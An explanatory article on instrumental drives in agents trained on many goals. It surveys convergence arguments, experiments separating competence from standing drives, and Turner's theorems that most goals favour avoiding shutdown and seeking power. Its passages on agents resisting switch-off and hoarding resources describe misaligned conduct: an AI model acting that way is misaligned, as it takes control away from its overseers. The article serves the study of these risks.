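# Instrumental drives shared across goals in agents trained on many goals

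## Agents trained on many goals and the question of shared drives

In AI research, an instrumental drive is an agent's tendency to pursue things that help with many different goals, such as money, information or staying switched on. The classic arguments for such drives are about an agent with one fixed goal, but developers now train many agents to pursue whichever goal they receive. For example, one robot arm can push a box to any spot on a table, and one language model can plan a trip or repair a program. Many of these goals require the same means, so training repeatedly rewards the agent for obtaining them. The agent might only become skilled at obtaining them, or it might also develop a tendency to pursue them when its current goal has no use for them.

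### A policy that takes the goal as an input

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (the position of every piece on a board, say), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps collects 0.99^15 = 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps collects 0.84.

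The discount factor can determine whether an agent should acquire a means to its goal, because doing so usually takes time now and helps only later. Suppose an agent that walks straight to its target arrives in 15 steps but succeeds only 90% of the time, while an agent that first spends two steps picking up a tool always succeeds. With γ = 0.99, picking up the tool gives the higher expected discounted return (0.84 against 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.77). With γ = 0.9, it gives the lower one (0.167 against 0.185), so the best policy skips the tool even though the tool makes success more likely.

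A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes a second input, the goal g. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Kaelbling in 1993. The goal usually stays fixed for a whole episode, and the reward depends on it. How often each goal comes up is the goal distribution, p(g), and training tries to maximise the expected return averaged over that distribution:

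```
J(π) = Σ_g p(g) · E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, g) ]
```

The objective is the policy's total discounted reward when it is given a goal as input, averaged over many draws of the goal. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robots that act on camera images and written commands, describes the same setup by treating the pair (state, goal) as a single larger state whose goal part never changes. A goal-conditioned agent is then an ordinary reinforcement learner with a larger state space.

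Each goal has its own term in this sum, and the policy's behaviour under one goal affects only that term. A learner with unlimited capacity and training could therefore maximise each term separately, and would not need to carry habits over from one goal to another. Real learners, however, store their behaviour for all goals in one set of network parameters, and their policies remain far from optimal. The sum also has no term for goals that never come up in training, so the agent's behaviour under those goals depends on how the network generalises.

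### Where the goals come from

The oldest way to supply many goals is to use target states. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box or puck to a given point in space. The arm received a reward of −1 at every step until the object was within a small distance of that point. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, removed the outside reward. Their agent chose its own targets from the observations its environment could produce, and the researchers gave it particular tasks only afterwards. On a small grid with a cliff, it learned to reach essentially all of the 38 reachable squares out of 48. In harder environments, its average success rate held fairly steady or rose slowly, while its success on individual goals varied widely.

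Target states can express only some goals. In one environment that Åström and colleagues used, a car must get over a hill at any speed, but a target state fixes both position and speed, so it cannot express this task. Written instructions are much less restrictive. Murphy describes one way to reward an agent for following them, in which a vision-language model turns the camera image and the instruction into two vectors, and the reward is how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Instructions can also describe goals that never appeared in training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, mention InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. They take this as a sign that the model had learned some fairly general representation of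 obedience.

The remaining way is to build many separate task environments, each with its own grader. Murphy distinguishes this from training on many goals in the strict sense, because the whole environment changes between tasks, not only the reward. A language-model agent might repair a program in one episode, graded by a set of tests, and fill a shopping basket in the next, graded by a script that checks the contents. The agent then gets its goal partly from the prompt and partly from the environment, and the environment's influence is harder to control. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger built a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain the choice. They tentatively suggest that subtle features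 of the environment were acting as an unintended goal input.

Target states have a practical advantage that the other formats mostly lack, which is that a failed episode can be reused as a success at a different goal. This helps because an untrained agent almost never hits a given target, so it almost never sees a reward to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues got around this problem with hindsight relabelling. For example, a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net fails to score, but it would have gone in if the net had stood further to the right. The algorithm stores the episode twice, once as a failure at the original goal and once as a success at the goal of putting the puck where it went. This is valid because the goal influences what the agent does but not how the puck slides given the agent's actions.

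In one toy problem, the agent must turn one string of n bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved this only up to n = 13. With relabelling, it solved the problem up to n = 50, where there are about a quadrillion possible strings. The method is still in use, and *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) extends it from single goals to sets of goals.

Relabelling also changes the mix of goals the network learns from. The extra goals are ones the agent happened to reach, which are easy at first and harder later, so the mix differs somewhat from the p(g) the designer chose.

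### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would show certain drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving themselves, protecting their goals from modification, protecting themselves from harm, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. The standard example, from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess robot. It can't play chess while switched off, so a capable enough robot that cares only about chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to want more space, time, energy and matter, since these help with almost any goal.

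Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name and form, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can still act for its goal;
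- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would work for those instead;
- cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning and many kinds of information;
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into what the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

Here, a means is anything useful for reaching a goal, and a convergent means is useful for a large share of possible goals.

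The thesis has more qualifications than its popular versions suggest. Information that could never change a decision is useless to the agent. Better technology is worth developing only if its benefits justify the resources spent on it, and an agent without easy ways to gather resources may do best not to gather them. But Bostrom points out that even a modest goal can give an agent reason to acquire resources without limit if acquiring them has no downside. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on collecting resources to keep checking that it has 32.

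Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed part of this mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the world into regions and give the agent a utility function that may ignore some of them. Extra resources only widen the agent's choice of actions, so taking resources from a region it does not care about never lowers the utility it can reach, provided that doing so causes it no lasting loss. The agent in their model does trade, but only while trading yields more than taking. They use this to respond to some critics who expected ethical behaviour because trade and cooperation are also convergent means. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved more general theorems about optimal agents and power.

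These arguments concern what an agent has reason to do given its goal. The philosopher Gallow observes that Bostrom recommends humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means, and the means follow from the ends by ordinary instrumental reasoning. The chess robot guards its power supply so that it can keep playing chess. If its goal were to play one game and then shut down, it would have no reason to resist the shutdown after the game. Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a felt pull like those people have. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent means for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

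### Why people train on many goals

One reason to train an agent on many goals is that a single system can then do many jobs. Andrychowicz and colleagues found with their robot arm that training on several goals can even be easier than training on one. There is also a safety argument, which starts from a known failure of agents with a single goal.

A proxy goal is something a trained agent pursues because it coincided with reward in training, though the designer was rewarding something else. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training mazes, so going to the corner gets almost as much reward as going to the cheese. They prove that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal. Suppose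 returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can produce that mouse. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is. The failure does occur in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported the first demonstrations, including an agent that could still get through game levels but no longer aimed to collect the coin.

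If the mouse receives its objective as an input, and that objective changes between episodes from cheese to the water bowl to the door, running to the corner fails most of the time. Only the goal input reliably predicts reward. An agent trained this way might be less likely to pursue something unintended. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list goal-conditioned training with written task descriptions among the proposed remedies.

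Training on varied tasks works by breaking the link between a proxy and the reward, which it does not do for every proxy. Ngo and colleagues agree that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, but they point out that many real tasks require resources, so training on them could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring resources. A convergent means by definition stays useful when the goal changes. Ngo and colleagues also describe an agent from the earlier misgeneralisation experiments that had to collect keys to open boxes. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected far more keys than it had boxes to open. That agent had only one task, but varying the task, as in the "cheese, then water" example, would not obviously have fixed the problem if every task had involved keys.

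Training does penalize a means whenever it is useless, though the penalty can be small. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the two-step detour with γ = 0.99, the tool is useless for 10% of goals. An agent that always picks it up loses 0.017 on each of those goals, or 0.0017 on average across all goals. That loss is well within the slack that allowed the corner-running mouse. The reward therefore does little to prevent the agent from learning to always pick up the tool, though this doesn't show that the agent will learn to do so.

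### What such training might leave behind

General research on how training shapes goals has not yet settled whether training an agent on many goals gives it tendencies that do not depend on the goal it receives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and still says that comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour in new settings.

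An agent might practise a hundred tasks in a simulated forest, ninety of which need wood, and then be told to stand on a nearby hill. If training has produced only shared competence, the agent walks to the hill and uses its skill with an axe only when a goal calls for wood. If training has produced a standing drive, the agent stops to cut wood on the way, and does much the same under other goals that wood does not serve. Training may instead have produced separate habits. The agent then cuts wood in forests, because nearly every forest episode began that way, but walks past a stack of logs in a warehouse, and it hoards coal in another group of tasks for unrelated reasons. Seeing the agent cut wood once is not enough to distinguish a standing drive from a local habit, which requires watching it under many goals that wood does not serve and in many different places.

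## Knowing how to obtain a means versus wanting it

An agent with shared competence pursues a means only when the means serves its given goal, while an agent with a standing drive also pursues it under goals it does not serve. Some standing drives are only habits, which disappear once they reduce the agent's reward. Others are valued ends, which persist even when they reduce reward because the agent acts as though having the means were valuable in itself.

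### Three agents and ten goals

Suppose the simulated forest has just ten goals, all equally frequent. Eight of them need wood (building a hut, say) and two do not (standing on a hill, or finding a lake). There is plenty of time, so gathering wood costs nothing. Three agents complete every goal they receive:

- Agent A gathers wood only for the eight goals that need it.
- Agent B also gathers wood in 60% of the episodes with the other two goals, but stops doing so if gathering costs reward.
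- Agent C always gathers wood.

Agent A gathers wood in 80% of all episodes, Agent B in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, and Agent C in 100%. All three earn the same reward, so the training score can't tell them apart. The overall gathering rate can't really do so either, because it mixes two unknown numbers. If q₁ is the rate under goals that need wood and q₀ is the rate under goals that do not, then:

```
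overall rate = 0.8 · q₁ + 0.2 · q₀
```

Many pairs of values give the same overall rate. A rate of 92% could come from Agent B, or from an agent that gathers wood in 90% of the episodes that need it and in all of the others. A rate of 80% does not necessarily mean shared competence either, because an agent that ignored its goal and gathered wood in a random 80% of episodes would have the same overall rate as Agent A but would fail a fifth of the goals that need wood.

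A standing drive is defined by q₀, the rate at which an agent gathers wood when wood does not serve its goal. To test for one, the experimenter can give the agent only goals of that kind, so that its overall gathering rate equals q₀. This test shows that B and C have a standing drive but not which of them values wood as an end. To find that out, the experimenter has to penalize gathering.

| Agent | All ten goals | Eight goals that need wood | Two goals that do not | The same two, when gathering costs reward |
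| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 92% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If an agent acts as though wood were worth v units of reward, it should stop gathering unneeded wood once the penalty for gathering it exceeds v. For Agent B, v is zero. A real agent might stop at a penalty of 0.01 or continue until the penalty reaches 0.5, so testing several penalties is more informative than testing one.

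The agent must also be able to respond to the penalty. A goal-conditioned policy does not usually receive the reward as an input. If the experimenter only subtracts points from the final score, a policy with fixed parameters will carry on as before, and a habit will look like a valued end. The experimenter can instead present the penalty in a form the agent already responds to, such as a toll at the edge of the forest, or continue training with the penalty in place and compare how quickly the gathering fades. The second test is harder to interpret, since enough further training might remove a valued end as well.

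Weak drives are easy to miss. If we run Agent B for five episodes with goals that don't require wood, there is a 99% chance of seeing it gather wood at least once. For an agent that gathered unneeded wood in only 5% of such episodes, we would need 59 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Testing what the agent gathers wood for

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version of this kind of test. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip getting them if they were going to arrive anyway. The noise it makes on the way is a side effect, because guaranteeing the noise would not change the robot's plan.

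The experimenter can separate Agent A, which wants wood for the hut, from Agent C, which wants wood anyway, by guaranteeing the hut. If the hut is already standing, Agent A has no use for wood, but Agent C still wants it. Guaranteeing enough wood in the agent's pack may not separate them, because Agent A would have no reason to gather more and Agent C might stop too, if it values having some wood.

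Ward and colleagues prove that these changes in behaviour reveal the agent's real reasons if two conditions hold. The agent must act optimally after every such change, and it must prefer one policy to another only when the preferred policy earns strictly more. Agent B violates the second condition because it gathers unneeded wood for no gain. The theorem therefore does not cover habits like Agent B's, though experimenters can still look for them.

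Ward and colleagues applied the definition to CoinRun, the platform game in which earlier experiments had produced agents that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it kept running, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. The researchers also tried the definition on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They told it to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 treated "monkey" as Agent A would treat wood, steering the conversation towards it first and moving on to "banana" once the user had said it.

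Such a test can mislead, as one of their cases shows. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, but a naive reading of the definition would imply that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Changing an agent's goal from "build a hut" to "stand on the hill" could likewise change more than its need for wood, so it helps to use many differently worded goals that don't require wood.

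### What a small valued end can cost

Agent C's behaviour may look harmless if it only involves a few extra logs. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that valuing a means even slightly can sometimes ruin an agent's performance. In their terms, a state's reward is what the agent earns for being there, while its value reflects what the agent can expect to earn from there onwards. A means can have low reward but high value. They study reward functions that mix in some of the value, so that the agent earns a little credit just for reaching the means.

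Their example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, which it can leave with only a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay, or go on to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always goes on to the terminal goal averages a reward of 0.01 × 99 / 1.02 = 0.97 per step.

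Suppose the altered reward for being at the instrumental goal is 5 instead of −1. An agent that always moves on then earns about 1.03 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 5. The best policy under the altered reward is therefore to stay there forever, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

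The result depends on the end being hard to revisit and the means being easy to keep. Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key. An agent whose goal is to shut down might likewise receive credit for each step towards shutdown. This would give it an unintended goal, to keep taking those steps, and so a reason to stay on.

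In these examples the mistake is in the reward function. Agent C would have to come to want wood through training that rewarded it only for completing goals, and Marklund and colleagues do not show that training on many goals would cause this. If it did, the agent could face the same choice between holding the means and finishing the task.

### Do instrumental goals differ in kind?

How likely training is to produce an agent like C depends partly on whether wanting something as a means differs fundamentally from wanting it as an end. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an online reference article, gives the usual account, in which something with terminal value is good whatever happens afterwards, while instrumental value depends on what the thing is expected to lead to. Wood for a hut loses its value if the owner decides not to build the hut. People mostly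 handle this distinction well in everyday life. Yudkowsky observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) that they usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone.

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the distinction, which is that a goal pursued only as a means comes with an implicit requirement not to spoil the other steps of the plan. Someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake does not mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But if they still need to buy cocoa, melting the oven on the way to the shop would stop them from baking the cake.

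They then consider a chef who cares only about their restaurant's success. The chef does not know what customers will order tomorrow, and other chefs are working on other dishes. Clean plates, counter space and money are convergent means, since nearly every dish needs them. A chef whose final goal was one cake might seize as much of these as possible, but a chef making the cake to help the restaurant succeed should leave them available and put the eggs back where colleagues can find them.

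On this view, an agent that wants wood only as a means should behave like Agent A, and should also avoid wasting trees that other goals might need. Agent B's extra gathering is then a lapse, and Agent C has a different kind of goal. But if the agent keeps its wood between episodes, then by the restaurant reasoning it has reason to stock up even when its current goal doesn't need any, because the next goal will need wood 80% of the time. An experimenter who wants to detect a standing drive should therefore empty the agent's pack between episodes and make sure the agent can expect this.

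Wentworth and Lorell hope developers could build an AI whose top-level goals are also of this friendlier kind, so that it would try not to interfere with other agents' plans. Several readers doubted this. One pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they share a goal, and predicted that an agent whose only goals were convergent means would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the implicit constraints would forbid this wherever it interfered with a wide range of other plans. Another reader noted that loud music in a wood at night disturbs no people but may disturb the squirrels, so somebody still has to decide whose plans count. These objections seem serious for the proposal, but they are less damaging to the narrower point that an agent should stop wanting a means when its plan no longer requires it.

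That narrower point describes what an instrumental goal is like, but doesn't tell us whether training will produce one. Richard Ngo, who with Chan and Mindermann raised the possibility that training could reinforce resource acquisition as a goal, thinks the line between means and ends is not sharp. He compares goals to genes. One could call the genes for chlorophyll "terminal", since they hardly ever change and other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. But they persist because they came early and so much now depends on them that they are hard to replace, not because evolution specially favors chlorophyll.

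Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. People start with some early values and find strategies for achieving them. The strategies then crystallise, becoming fixed enough to give rise to further strategies of their own. On this view, goals differ in how much they influence other goals and how hard they are to replace, and both are matters of degree. Agents A, B and C would be points on a scale, and an agent could move along it if training kept rewarding a means together with the goals it served.

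Many people work at a job for decades without growing to love it, which is hard to explain if useful strategies generally turn into values. People also come to love some activities after trying them once, before those activities have been useful to them. And beliefs seem to affect means and ends differently. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn that it is not healthy, while someone who likes the taste will not. A supporter of Ngo's view can reply that subgoals are like a company's employees. Most employees are fired when they stop helping, but some become entrenched and start to influence the management.

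The cost test could give some evidence on whether means and ends differ in kind. If they do, agents should tend either to forgo unneeded wood when it requires the slightest sacrifice or to sacrifice a lot for it. If Ngo is right, many agents should fall in between, and the amount an agent will give up for wood should rise gradually as training makes wood more central to its other strategies.

### Ability, wanting and general intelligence

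A different argument links wanting to ability. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, defines wanting by behaviour, with no claim about feelings. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but the word would start to seem appropriate if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

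A long task in a complicated world involves many surprises, and an agent that changes its target after each one won't finish. Soares therefore expects agents that are good at such tasks to behave as if they want things, and considers this almost a tautology. Such an agent would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

All three agents want wood in this sense when they are building a hut. If a river blocks the way to the trees, they look for a bridge. The argument does not imply that they still want wood when the goal is to stand on the hill. Critics raised essentially this objection, that an agent might want only what its current prompt specifies. A defender replied that such an agent would be much safer but would still want things. Agent A fits that description. An agent with a single planner that accepts any goal could be extremely persistent about each goal and carry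 nothing over to the next.

Soares's second claim, which has less support in the post, is that an AI may not want the outcome it was trained to pursue. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The difference became clear when they invented birth control. If training on the ten goals similarly left an agent wanting a mix of things that had accompanied reward, wood would be an obvious candidate, and the agent would resemble Agent C. The first claim is compatible with any of the three agents, so the case for Agent C depends on the second.

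The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022) argues in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* that useful AI depends on convergence. If no two problems had any steps in common, each would need its own method, and general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense. An algorithm that classifies images is valuable because it works on images in general and so many tasks involve them. It would be useless if it could classify only one image. By the same reasoning, people want AI that is good at getting resources such as money, because that makes it more useful.

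One commenter, Logan Zoellner, objected that generality really rests on a preference for simple explanations, which would help an algorithm both play Go and factor large numbers even though the two tasks share no subgoals. The reply was that people mostly use different methods for the two tasks, and that computing power is useful for both. Whoever is right, the argument is about shared competence. It implies that all three agents will be good at gathering wood, but gives no reason to expect B or C over A.

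Erik Jenner accepted most of tailcalled's argument but pointed out that a task may need some resources without needing as many as an optimiser would take. Building advanced nanotechnology, for example, requires experiments and computing power. Stopping people from interfering might raise the chance of success a little further, but nobody wants the AI to do that. In the forest, an agent could cut down every tree to make sure it can build one hut, yet leave the trees alone whenever its goal is to stand on the hill. Its rates in the table would match Agent A's, so experimenters also need to record how much wood the agent takes when it needs some.

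## Why most goals favour keeping options open

Agent A gathers wood in 80% of its episodes because eight of its ten goals need wood. That share was an assumption of the example. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) showed that the layout of an environment can produce similar majorities across a very wide range of goals. If one action leaves an agent with more places to end up than another, most goals tend to favour the first action. A switched-off agent usually has nowhere else to go, so most goals give an agent a reason to stay on.

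The theorems give the share of goals for which keeping options open is best. What a particular agent does under each goal is a separate question. For an agent that accepts any goal, both questions have practical answers, because people give it one goal after another.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues start with an environment that has states, actions and rules but no rewards. They then ask what an optimal agent would do under each possible way of assigning rewards to the states. A policy determines how much time the agent will spend in each state, with later time discounted. At any point the agent therefore has a set of possible futures, which shrinks to one once it is shut off, and the reward function only determines which future is best.

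They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, a common view in philosophy. Let V*_R(s) be the return of an optimal agent that starts in state s with reward function R. The power of s is roughly the average of V*_R(s) over many reward functions:

```
POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]
```

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for starting in s. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

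Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there will pick the better of the two, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. With k states to choose from, the average is k/(k + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before. An option also adds less if the agent can't make full use of it. If the agent can visit the neighbouring state but must come straight back, its power is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

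These numbers depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, the switched-off state would have the most power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent means, but that the claim may not predict much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals.

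### Swapping rewards between states

Turner and colleagues use symmetry to avoid having to choose how to average over goals. Their main example, put in terms of rooms, is a fork in a corridor, with rooms a and b on the left and rooms c and d on the right. The agent can stay in a, c or d indefinitely, but it has to leave b after one step and return to a. The right side therefore offers everything the left side does, with c in place of a and d in place of b, and it also lets the agent stay in d.

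If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards on the left with the matching rewards on the right makes going right strictly better, because the agent can now do on the right whatever it would have done on the left. Different reward functions remain different after the swap. So among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

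The swap does not always turn rewards that make right the better choice into rewards that make left better. Suppose a patient agent gets a reward of 0.75 for each step in a, 1 for each step in d, and nothing elsewhere. It should go right and settle in d. After the swap, the 0.75 is in c and the 1 is in b. The agent should still go right, because it can settle in c for 0.75 per step, while going back and forth between a and b would average only 0.5. Right is therefore the better choice under more rearrangements of these rewards than left is.

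Whether an agent favours keeping options open depends partly on how much it values future reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0, it considers only the reward for its next step, so having more options later makes no difference.

The argument about shutdown takes the opposite extreme, in which γ approaches 1 and only the long-run average reward counts. The agent can never leave the switched-off state, but if it stays on, it can end up in many other states. Turner and colleagues prove that at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function then make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the switched-off state. To do that, the agent has to avoid ever being switched off. The conclusion is weaker for states the agent can leave. A robot might idle in the middle of a room for a while, even though few goals would have it stay there forever.

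"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies this idea to Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. The paper keeps the game's rules but replaces its usual score with arbitrary rewards for each state. If a ghost is just to the left, going left leads to one frozen "game over" screen, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now, although few of them resemble the real score.

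An optimal agent doesn't always head for the most powerful state it can find. In one small environment, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another leads to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* concludes that where optimal agents tend to go depends on where they start. For example, an agent already beside its target has little reason to travel to a distant gold mine, even if the gold would serve many other goals.

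### Rearranging what an agent aims at

Training rarely produces optimal policies, but in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the argument does not require optimality. They describe a decision-maker only by p(X | θ), the probability that it brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter might be a utility function, a reward function or a number. Informally, a decision-maker is retargetable if changing its parameter changes the outcome.

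Suppose Pac-Man can end up in three ways: dying now, eating a cherry or eating an apple. The agent chooses the outcome with the highest utility, and the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. The orbit of a parameter is the set of all its rearrangements, which here has six members:

| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Best outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
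| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six orderings, and survival is best in the other four. Any three different utilities give the same count. If two of the utilities are equal, the orbit is smaller, but death can still be best in a third of the orderings. For example, utilities of 10, 0 and 0 have three distinct orderings, and death is best in one.

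Let A contain only death, and let B contain the cherry and the apple. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Here, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this. Turner and Tadepalli prove that when this condition holds, at least as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A.

That bound is weaker than the table, where B wins by two to one. The stronger bound comes from there being a second useful swap, between death and the apple. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

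- each of them turns every parameter in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B;
- the parameters they produce are all ones that the procedure is allowed to have;
- two different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Their Theorem 3.6 says that for any such procedure, every orbit satisfies

```
(number of members favouring B)  ≥  n · (number of members favouring A)
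```

So B does at least as well as A in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit. For Pac-Man, n is 2, so the share is at least two thirds.

The proof is by counting. Applying the first rearrangement to every orbit member that favours A gives equally many parameters that favour B, because a rearrangement can be undone and so never turns two parameters into the same one. Each of the other n − 1 rearrangements gives another group of the same size. By the third condition the groups do not overlap, so together they contain n times as many parameters as the group that favours A. In the table, the first two rows favour death. The other four rows come from swapping death with the cherry, which gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping death with the apple, which gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10).

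The third condition is easy to overlook, but the proof depends on it. Turner and Tadepalli construct an artificial rule that favours death in three of six orderings and survival in the other three. Each ordering that favours death has two swaps that lead to survival, but this doesn't give survival a two-to-one majority, because the six swaps lead to only three different orderings, two swaps to each.

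The theorem does not require the agent to maximise anything. An agent that always picks the worst outcome for its utility function also dies in only two of the six orderings. For an agent that usually picks the best outcome but sometimes makes mistakes, death is the most likely outcome in only two orderings. An agent that picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3 is more likely to survive than to die in two orderings, and equally likely to do either in the other four. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, as long as B contains n copies of A. The theorem does not apply to a rule that always chooses death whatever its parameter, because such a rule is not retargetable.

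The bound also gets stronger as the number of options grows. Suppose the fork in the corridor has a third branch that leads to an off switch. The agent could now stay for good in any of four states: the switched-off state and rooms a, c and d. Under the 2019 theorem, avoiding the off switch is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. The newer theorem raises this bound to three quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

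### Montezuma's Revenge and better learning algorithms

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in which another agent got stuck at the top of a ladder. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

The agent's first move can be up, down, left, right or jump. If the parameter gives each move its own reward, the agent is four-fold retargetable away from "down", so at least four fifths of each orbit favour some other move or are indifferent. This remains true if the agent has to learn the rewards by trial and error. If it makes T attempts and tries a random alternative on a fraction ε of them, it finds the best move with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T, which is 99.4% for 100 attempts with ε = 0.2.

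Now suppose the agent can survive only by climbing down. Most rewards attached to moves would still favour something else, so the agent would usually die. Most rewards attached to final outcomes would favour climbing down, since most outcomes require the agent to be alive. The theorem therefore gives opposite predictions depending on whether its parameter describes moves or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over outcomes more worrying and also more useful. People mostly give agents goals about outcomes, such as a box in the right place or a repaired program.

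Turner and Tadepalli next ask whether the agent leaves the first room. If the reward depends on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps, many more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, with different places, scores and collections of items. An optimal agent would therefore leave under the vast majority of reward functions. Such reward functions are mostly noise, so they also try a more natural kind, which gives a fixed reward for each type of item the agent has at the end. Only one of the four types, the key, is in the first room, so for at least three quarters of the rearrangements of the four rewards, an optimal agent is at least as likely to leave as to stay.

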